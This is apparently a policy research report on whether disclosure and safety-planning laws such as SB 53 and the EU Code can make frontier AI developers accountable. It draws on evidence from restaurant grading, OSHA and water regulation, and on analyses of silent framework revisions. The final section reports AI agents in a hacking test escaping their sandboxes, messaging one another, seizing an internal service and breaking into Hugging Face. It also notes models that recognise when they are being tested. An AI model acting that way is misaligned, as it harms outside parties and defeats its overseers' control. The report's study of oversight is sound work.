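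Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. They also found that restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene before the cards. Together these results covered almost the whole chain, from diners noticing the grade to fewer people getting sick. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61 percent of the debates it identified. The research that proposed the action cycle also relied on the illness result.

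The illness result has not held up. In 1998, admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. This comparison, called a difference-in-differences design, works only if the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that the trends differed. Southern California was recovering from one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which had not affected northern California. Orange County, which borders Los Angeles, introduced no grades, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades that year, it showed the same apparent benefit.

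Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, though insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and that grading might have helped neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that for this to be true, the benefit would have had to spread across 55,000 square miles within three months, before inspectors could have graded most restaurants in Los Angeles. The outbreak is a much more plausible explanation.

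Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so those have not been overturned. But the score result is now harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue against the possibility that inspectors simply became more lenient once a bad grade could drive away customers. That may be what happened. The revenue result remains good evidence that customers can create pressure when the information is a single letter they see on the door before entering.

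Disclosure laws seem to have much less effect when the information is about data security. Every American state requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data, partly in the hope that fear of losing customers will make companies protect it. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that hackers had been stealing card numbers from Home Depot, a chain of home-improvement stores, for months. They took 56 million. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines debit-card sales at 302 of the chain's stores over 20 weeks around the news. It compares 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not, on the assumption that angry customers would leave mainly where they had somewhere else to go.

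The study found no sign that customers left. The sales estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a loss or gain of up to about 18 percent, but the estimate for store visits makes a drop in visits of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The method would also miss any loss of customers that affected both groups of stores equally. The study covers one breach at one retailer and tests only the pressure link in the argument for disclosure.

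Notification laws may still reduce harm in other ways. By the end of 2009, 45 states had adopted such laws, at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used this variation and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent. Part of that reduction could come from people who froze their credit after receiving a letter, even if no company improved its security. A later article, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws. That result is hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, the statistics also begin to include breaches that companies would once have kept quiet. Early counts of AI incidents will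 be hard to interpret for the same reason.

Data breach notification laws differ in whom a company must tell, and this may matter more than whether it must tell anyone. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that requiring notice to state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10 percent, while basic notice to consumers had only small effects.

### Publicity has more effect when someone can use it

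Each year, the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces it regulates. In 2009 it standardized a policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff it did not announce, which in most regions was $40,000. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but is far more likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this difference in publicity to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violations themselves.

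OSHA's press releases mainly affected other employers. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73 percent fewer violations, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, with smaller effects up to 50 kilometers away. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The 2017 draft of Johnson's article put the figure at 40 or more, so the estimate evidently depends on the method, but even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

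In the draft, after a press release, nearby employers improved substantially where unions were strong but not at all where unions were weak. The effect was also larger in places with robust local newspapers, according to Johnson's 2022 slides. The agency wrote the same kind of press release everywhere, but it changed practice only where workers could use it to demand safer conditions. Customers occasionally acted too. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavoring manufacturer one week after a press release about it.

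Investors can also be an effective audience. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. A 2017 study by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these companies' mines with other mines before and after the change. Safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11 percent. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarizes an earlier version of the study, which covered 151 mine owners and found a 13 percent fall in injuries. Productivity also declined, which suggests that the mines made real and costly changes. Congress passed the rule three months after an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine in West Virginia, so some of the improvement may reflect other pressure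 on listed companies. Still, the study is a fairly direct test of scrutiny, because the law made investors more likely to see the safety records without making new information public.

A field experiment in China measured the effect of public scrutiny separately from that of publication. The government publishes hourly emissions from 24,620 major plants, so anyone can see which ones exceed their legal limits, yet a third of them did in 2019. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which violators would face complaints from citizen volunteers. Over eight months, public complaints to the regulator on Weibo, a social media platform, cut violations by more than 60 percent. Private complaints with essentially the same wording cut them by about 25 percent. When the researchers added ten likes and shares to a post, regulators became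 nearly 65 percent more likely to investigate on site.

This is stronger causal evidence than the other studies offer, because the plants that received complaints were chosen at random. The effect may not be as large elsewhere, since local officials in China have unusual reasons to worry about visible public anger. But officials already had all the data they needed to punish the violators, and many acted only when someone complained in public. Publishing safety frameworks could similarly achieve little until somebody writes about a particular breach and an authority has to respond.

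### Organizations can learn from their own reports, or game them

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send their customers a yearly report on water quality that lists any violation of federal limits. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the larger ones, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent. The most serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

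Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, studied water suppliers across the country from 1990 to 2001. The smallest suppliers only had to provide a report on request, while larger ones had to publish it in a newspaper, mail it or put it online. The study matched similar suppliers on either side of these size limits and estimated that disclosure reduced health-related violations by about 33 percent, with the improvement lasting at least four years. Suppliers seemed to respond to having to disclose at all. Any extra effect of mailing the report or posting it online was too uncertain to rely on.

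It is not obvious why the reports worked, because almost nobody can switch water suppliers. Political pressure is a possible explanation, but the effect was no larger where customers were richer or had particular political leanings. Baker and colleagues think that, most likely, suppliers learned about their own weaknesses by collecting and reporting the figures. They inferred this by ruling out the alternatives, because they could not observe it directly. Their study is the best evidence from older disclosure laws for the planning route, in which a duty to report changes an organization from within. But the suppliers were learning how to meet limits that the government had already set, using tests that it had specified.

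A company can also improve its reported figures without improving anything else. Baker and colleagues found no evidence that water suppliers had added more disinfectant to kill bacteria, which would raise the level of potentially carcinogenic by-products. An earlier study had found that suppliers in Massachusetts timed or placed their water samples to avoid detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not check for this because it would have meant going through paper files for more than 46,000 suppliers.

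The clearest failure is the report cards on heart surgery that New York and Pennsylvania began publishing in the early 1990s, which listed death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that any adjustment misses, and the easiest way to look better is to turn away the worst cases. Data on deaths after surgery would leave out the patients who were turned away, so a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues used national Medicare data on elderly patients at risk for heart surgery, including those who never had an operation. They found that surgeons and hospitals did select healthier patients. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall they led to more spending and worse health, especially for the sickest patients. The researchers concluded that the report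 cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

Phillip Leslie, the coauthor of the restaurant study, similarly warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that graded health insurers might change their behavior to suit the criteria, even if the criteria were poor. A frontier developer has even more freedom than a surgeon because it chooses many of its own tests and how to report them.

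### Laws that make companies write their own safety plans

Unlike the laws above, some laws require a company to decide for itself what counts as safe, and SB 53 and the EU Code resemble those more closely. In a 2003 article, the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this approach management-based regulation and contrasted it with two older ones. A government can tell companies which equipment or methods to use, but then it has to know what works. It can also limit the harm companies cause and let them choose how to meet the limit, but then it has to be able to measure the result. Under management-based regulation, the government instead orders each company to study its own operations, identify the dangers and write down how it will control them.

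Coglianese and Lazer argue that this makes sense when companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and when the harm is hard to measure. Both conditions describe frontier AI well. Nobody has a reliable measure of the harm to publish, which makes ordinary disclosure unpromising but is also a reason to require safety frameworks.

Laws that require companies to write their own plans for managing risk can be strict or lenient. Under the food-safety system HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a meat plant must identify each step at which contamination could occur, set a limit such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitor it, and record what it does when a reading falls short. Government inspectors visit the plant and can check its records against the thermometer. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 is much more lenient. It requires factories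 to plan how they could use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plan. SB 53 is stricter than the Massachusetts act because a large frontier developer must follow its own framework, but it provides no inspectors, and few AI safeguards can be checked with a measurement as simple as temperature.

In 2007, Lori Bennear, one of the researchers behind the water studies, published the best-known estimate of what such laws achieve. Fourteen states had adopted planning laws for toxic pollution in the 1990s. Bennear used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those covered by the laws with those in other states. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution in the first place. The difference faded after about six years.

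This is encouraging for the planning route, because the laws did not tell the plants what to do or how much to cut. It has three weaknesses as evidence for AI. Companies reported their own releases and may have changed how they estimated them. States that passed such laws may also have differed from the others in ways not captured in the data. The most serious weakness is that a factory saves money when it wastes less solvent, because it buys less. Many of the measures that planning uncovered probably paid for themselves, and the effect may have faded because the plants ran out of such measures. A developer that delays a model to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons saves nothing comparable. Coglianese and Lazer expected planning to work best where a company's interests overlap with the public's, and they doubted it would do much elsewhere unless the government could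 tell a serious plan from a perfunctory one.

The salmonella outbreak that misled the restaurant researchers is a small piece of evidence for such plans. Egg producers adopted HACCP procedures, tested for salmonella and vaccinated their hens, and Ho and colleagues think this response probably played a substantial part in ending the outbreak. If so, safety planning caused much of the drop in illness that people had credited to restaurant grades. But the producers feared for their business, and laboratory tests could show them within days whether their precautions were working.

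### What the successes had in common

For disclosure to succeed, first, the harm or something closely tied to it must occur often enough to count. Water suppliers exceed limits and mines injure workers every year, so both the companies and their critics soon learn whether things are improving. Second, the figures must be comparable. An A grade means the same thing at neighboring restaurants, and a reader can compare mines by citations per inspection hour. Third, the audience must have both a reason and a way to act, as unionized workers did and Home Depot's customers apparently did not. Fourth, a regulator with the power to impose sanctions usually backed the disclosure. OSHA's press releases announced fines, and the Chinese complaints worked by prompting action from officials who could impose them.

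In the clearest successes, the disclosures also compared companies with standards the companies had not written, and an outsider had often done the checking. Los Angeles County needed about 75,000 inspections in 2003 to support its restaurant grades, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Breach-notification laws, which require companies to report an event but don't measure them against any standard, have a weaker record.

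One partial exception is the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal program that began in the 1980s and makes companies report how much toxic pollution they release, whether or not the releases are legal. Romanosky and colleagues describe research that found companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of the first disclosure, and later research that found the companies whose shares had fallen most made the largest cuts in emissions. The companies reported their own releases without an inspector, but they all used the same unit, pounds.

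The table applies these conditions to frontier AI. The judgments in the last column are rough and concern the laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | Example from another industry | Frontier AI | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, measurable harm | Violations of drinking-water limits | Catastrophes are rare by definition, and SB 53 excludes harm that builds up through small incidents | Mostly not |
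| Comparable figures | One grading scale for all restaurants | Each developer chooses its own thresholds and many of its own tests | No |
| An audience able to act | Unionized workers; investors in mines | Staff, investors, journalists and officials can act; ordinary customers have little reason to | Partly |
| A regulator with sanctions | OSHA, which fines employers | California's Attorney General can sue and the European Commission can fine, but neither law provides for routine inspections like OSHA's | Partly |
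| A standard written by someone else | Legal limits on factory emissions | California holds developers to their own frameworks; the EU Code prescribes a process but leaves the main risk thresholds to the developer | Mostly not |

### How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

One reason for optimism is that there are few frontier AI companies. OSHA's inspectors oversee about 8 million workplaces, and Baker and colleagues needed data on tens of thousands of water suppliers, but one competent team could read every frontier safety framework in a few weeks. The companies are also famous. Johnson found that publicity worked best where local newspapers were strong, and a leading AI developer that broke a safety promise would attract press coverage worldwide. Its competitors would notice too, much as employers near a publicized workplace did.

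AI developers also depend on employees who are hard to replace and who may have as much bargaining power as any union. But factory workers used the press releases to protect themselves, while an AI researcher who objects to a weak safeguard is mostly protecting strangers and may give up a lot of money to do so. It is unclear whether enough of these employees will act, and the studies of factories and mines can't resolve that question.

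The main argument against expecting similar results in AI concerns measurement. Most of the successful laws relied on measuring something that predicts harm but is more common than disasters, such as a missing guardrail or bacteria in a water sample. Frontier AI would need a similar measure, and it would have to predict catastrophic harm well enough that improving it made people safer. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and they use this to justify drawing on history and comparisons with other industries. That is reasonable when better evidence is missing, but the same gap makes the comparisons less reassuring, because a developer that reports better test results may have become safer or may, like the surgeons, have avoided the difficult cases.

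When harm is rare, companies also lose the feedback that made planning effective. An egg producer whose precautions failed would find out from the next laboratory test, but an AI developer with inadequate safeguards against a biological attack may see nothing wrong for years. Its written plan can look as good as one that works. Tests by outside experts could supply some of this feedback, but only if the developer lets them try hard enough to find a failure.

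The published research probably makes disclosure look better than it is. Economists need good data, so they tend to study industries where the government already counts violations and injuries in a standard way. Disclosure is also most likely to work in those industries. Even there, the results vary. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards on nursing homes had only a minimal effect on which homes patients chose, and the effect of school grades on house prices faded over time.

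Figures such as 33 or 73 percent are therefore a poor guide to what SB 53 will achieve. The evidence is more useful for choosing among the routes. It offers little support for relying on customers, and moderate support for reports to authorities and for planning, at least while planning still turns up improvements that companies are willing to pay for. Public criticism could work well if somebody turned the frameworks into specific findings that readers could compare across companies. OSHA's press releases provided such findings, since each named the employer, the rules it had broken and the fine. California could issue a similar announcement about an AI developer, but the broken rule would usually be one the developer had written for itself.

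## Do the published documents say enough to be checked?

The published documents say only enough for a partial check. An outsider can usually tell whether a developer has published a document it promised to publish. It is much harder to tell whether the developer ran the tests it promised or built safeguards that meet its own standard, because the promises are often vague and most of the evidence stays inside the company. Developers also rewrite their promises, and their own accounts of these revisions don't clearly identify most of the changes.

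### A precise promise and a vague one

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is a public assessment of the dangers of Anthropic's models. If seven months went by without a new report, anyone could point out that Anthropic had broken its promise.

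xAI's framework of June 2026 contains a much vaguer one. The company applies "a systemic risk acceptance criteria", with "a margin of security", to decide whether each risk is acceptable. It is hard to think of anything an outsider could observe that would show xAI had failed to do this. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their frameworks, shows that the wording replaced something more definite. xAI had previously set itself the condition that a system must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a published test of honesty. That was a very low standard, but an outsider could run the test and see whether a model met it.

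Precise wording isn't always enough to let outsiders check a claim. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) carefully defines a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. A footnote gives the example that if the effective computing power behind AI models normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth, because two years of normal progress would fit into one. But Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been crossed, partly from information about its own research that outsiders don't have. A journalist could not catch a false answer, though an employee or an auditor might.

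Precise commitments help a company notice when it has broken them. On the policy's version-history page, Anthropic (2026) admits that a round of tests in 2024 ended three days after the three-month deadline then in force. Nobody outside the company could have known when the tests ended. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

Anthropic could break its RSP without breaking the law. It describes the RSP as voluntary and publishes a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53. Anyone who finds that the company broke a promise therefore has to check which document contains it before calling the breach a violation of SB 53.

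### How specific are the frameworks as a whole?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organization SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ranged from 0 percent, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if it was exemplary. A statement that the company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may". The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute them.

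Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most developers could apparently promise much more without devising new practices.

These figures do not measure the share of promises that an outsider can check. The criteria also reward a company for having a risk officer or an internal auditor, and a short framework with a few clear promises would score badly. Some of the detailed results are more relevant. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms others could verify, how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Google DeepMind's framework at the time also let the company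 justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. An outsider checking such a decision would also have to know how dangerous those models were.

Stelling and colleagues judged only the text, so a developer may be more or less careful than its score suggests. xAI, for example, had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 21 percent, while AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers companies' conduct, gave them 20 and 5 percent. The ranking evidently depends on whether reviewers consider conduct as well as text. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Several developers, including Anthropic, have since replaced the versions that the study scored.

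The researchers conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold them accountable. If so, the frameworks are better suited to reducing risk through companies' own planning than through public criticism or enforcement.

### What developers reveal when they revise a framework

Checking a promise also requires knowing whether it was in force at the time. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes a justification for any material change. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much a reader would learn about such changes from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post.

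Zhu tried to collect every public version of the same twelve developers' frameworks and found all but three of the known ones. The collection has 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Seven developers had issued at least two labeled versions, which made 19 pairs of consecutive versions. For five of these pairs, all Anthropic's, the company had published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu's main analysis covers twelve of the other pairs.

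Zhu's unit of analysis is the commitment, a statement that binds a developer to a practice, however weakly. Zhu looked for the counterpart of each old commitment in the next version, and then for new commitments, which gave 710 in all. A change counted as material, rather than stylistic, if it altered the scope of a commitment, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the developer is bound, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result.

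Zhu classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is "announced" if the reader would learn which commitment changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not how it changed. Otherwise it is "silent". These four revisions, all of which loosened a commitment, illustrate the categories.

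| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Developer's account | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No external release of a model with "high" risk | Release allowed if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Changelog gives the old rule and the new one | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
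| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress gives "2x" as an example | No figure | Blog post describes the definitions as "sharpened" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at the company's discretion | None of twelve changelog items mentions it | Silent |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It has two forms, because a partial announcement can count either way. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then

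strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient rate = S ÷ M.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both kinds, is (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64 percent (95 percent confidence interval 59 to 69 percent). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118 ÷ 392, or 30 percent (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 35 percent).

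The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. Zhu leaves them out of the rate. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 percent. Coarser counting lowers the rate. When Zhu treated each section of a framework as one unit, and counted it as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate was 49 percent and the lenient rate 20 percent.

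Long explanations still left changes unclear. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite is more than 14,000 words long and explains why the company gave up some unilateral commitments, yet it does not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The redlines showed changes more clearly. Zhu traced one as a test, and it marked all five material changes, while the two prose summaries Anthropic published with it left two of the five unclear.

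Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes, the share falls to a little under half. The 75 percent figure includes commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which Zhu coded as weakened. Without these mixed cases, it is 70 percent.

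Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, they made 70 percent of weakenings silently, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, and the silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers seem to mention the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they are less likely to make clear whether the promise became weaker or stronger. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. People who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

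**Before and after SB 53.** The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before the act took effect in January 2026 and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards. These figures don't show whether the law changed how open developers are, because there are very few revisions and mostly different companies made them. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and their rates moved in opposite directions, Anthropic's from 56 to 67 percent and Google DeepMind's from 75 to 48 percent. The seven-point gap between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. There is also little reason to expect a large effect, because SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework but not to list the commitments that changed.

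A system built on Anthropic's Claude first classified all 710 commitments, using rules Zhu wrote. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. In later checks, other runs of Claude classified all the commitments again, and Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases. No human other than Zhu classified the commitments independently, and Zhu had also framed the hypothesis. It is also awkward that Anthropic is one of the companies under study.

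The checks show that the strict rate and the predominance of weakenings are fairly solid, but the lenient rate is not. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, and Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The re-examination of disputed cases and a review that followed it cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent. Models from the same family may also share mistakes, which agreement among them would not reveal.

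When a developer revises its framework without saying what changed, the revision is harder to scrutinize, but outsiders can still do it if both versions are public. Anyone can compare the two files with free software, though deciding which of a hundred edits matter takes patience and judgment. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. The EU Code already requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed, but a line as general as Microsoft's might satisfy that requirement.

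Sometimes the older text is missing. Zhu found that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that SB 53 covers, lists three earlier versions that its host website no longer provided. Readers could see what Anthropic said it had changed but could not verify it. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number. The whole framework no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.

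### Can outsiders check the test results?

SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports that summarize their risk assessments, but readers may be unable to verify even an honest summary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to economic effects. Companies generally reported many tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but they often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the test questions can appear more capable, or safer, than it is.

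The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and companies used these to publish information that had not been public before. The 2025 index added several new companies and new indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says that the researchers also set stricter standards for several indicators. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, since companies scored in both years also dropped, Meta by 29 points, Mistral by 37 and OpenAI by 14. Part of the fall came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. It is unclear how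 much of the rest is due to stricter scoring.

The index is only indirect evidence about safety disclosures, because many of its indicators cover subjects such as data workers and carbon emissions. A company could withhold all of that and still report fully on biological weapons risks. The scores for xAI are more direct evidence. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI shared no information about its models' risks or the steps it took to reduce them, although it had already published a framework. A framework describes what a company intends to do in general, so readers also need a report on each model to know what the company did. The 2025 index came out just before SB 53 made such reports compulsory, so it cannot show whether the law has helped.

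Full disclosure would not guarantee accuracy either. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so developers as well as the public may miss a dangerous capability.

### What stays out of sight

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Anthropic also redacts parts of its Risk Reports, for example to protect details of its training methods and the names of organizations it works with. Readers can usually still check a promise when a partner's name is removed, but not when the missing information is a test result or the score that would have triggered stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires developers to describe each redaction, so readers at least know that something is missing.

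In Europe, the public may see only a summary of the Model Report, or nothing. An outsider who suspects that a signatory has skipped a test therefore has much less information than an official who has the report. Zhu points out that the AI Office, which also receives each update to a framework, could calculate the silent revision rate for every signatory without new powers.

Internal deployment is the largest gap. A company can use a model for months to write code, generate training data or test other models before releasing it, if it ever does. SB 53 keeps summaries of the risks from this use confidential, so the public has no regular way to learn what the models are doing.

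Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should report about this. They propose questions in four categories:

- capabilities, including how internal models differ from released ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use;
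- usage, including which tasks the models perform, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- safety measures, including how the company monitors the models and whether anyone has tried to make them fool the monitors;
- governance, including who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it will respond to alarming behavior.

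The proposal's definition includes publicly available models if the company also uses them for sensitive work, such as research or maintaining its own infrastructure. If it excluded them, a developer could avoid the questions by releasing a model that it still relied on internally.

Some of the questions would produce much more useful answers than others. The share of training changes that a human expert reviews is a number, so readers could track it over time and compare companies, and an employee who knew it was false could say so. Scores on tests of AI research are less promising because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, the best models may be close to the maximum score on their suggested tests. Asking which safety measures are "in place" encourages the kind of general description that already fills the frameworks.

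### Does security justify the secrecy?

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, get around it. Details of how a company uses its models could reveal its research strategy to competitors. Charnock and colleagues also warn that news of a large shift of computing power toward internal research might prompt rivals to speed up their own.

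The researchers propose giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get summaries, sometimes after a delay, while regulators and trusted outside experts would see sensitive material through secure channels. Developers would update test scores after each major change to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The researchers concede that this would not remove every objection, since a regulator might dislike what it learned.

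The reply is partly convincing, since enforcement and emergency warnings don't require the public to see everything. Public criticism does suffer when details are withheld. But someone who has read the whole file could restore part of what critics lose, while giving an attacker little help, by publishing a short statement confirming that the company ran the tests it promised and when.

But the need for secrecy explains only some of the vagueness. A company doesn't protect any secret by writing that it "may" pause development instead of saying when it will. When Stelling and colleagues scored the documents, the best score for security measures was 74 percent, for Amazon, which wrote nearly three pages of detail and named its encryption standards. No company scored above 40 percent for its safeguards against misuse. If fear of attackers were the main reason for loose wording, the sections on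 protecting model weights should have been among the vaguest. The researchers suggest the gap exists because security teams could borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity, while safeguards for AI have no such precedent. Vagueness is easier to excuse when it comes from uncertainty about what works than when it comes from evasion, but confidential reporting would not remove that uncertainty.

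The argument that authorities can see what the public cannot also applies better to Europe than to California. The AI Office receives the Model Report, while Cal OES receives only summaries about internal use. SB 53 does not require developers to send the state unredacted copies of the documents they publish.

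## Do authorities learn of dangerous incidents in time?

In the best-documented case so far, authorities did not learn of the incident in time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require a report, and a leading European legislator complained that the EU had heard about the break-in from a company blog post. Reports to authorities can reduce risk only if they arrive while someone can still act on them. OpenAI later published enough dates to check whether a report could have arrived in time.

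### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent is an AI model that can take many steps on its own, such as writing and running programs, to finish a task. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran them without some of the safeguards its public products have, so the test would show their full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. The models included a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold to customers.

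The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it then |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | A team inside OpenAI |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to the hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
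| July 5 | After an outage, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's security team, which repaired and rebuilt the service |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents got back onto the internet | Apparently no one |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion itself |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
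| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect it to the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

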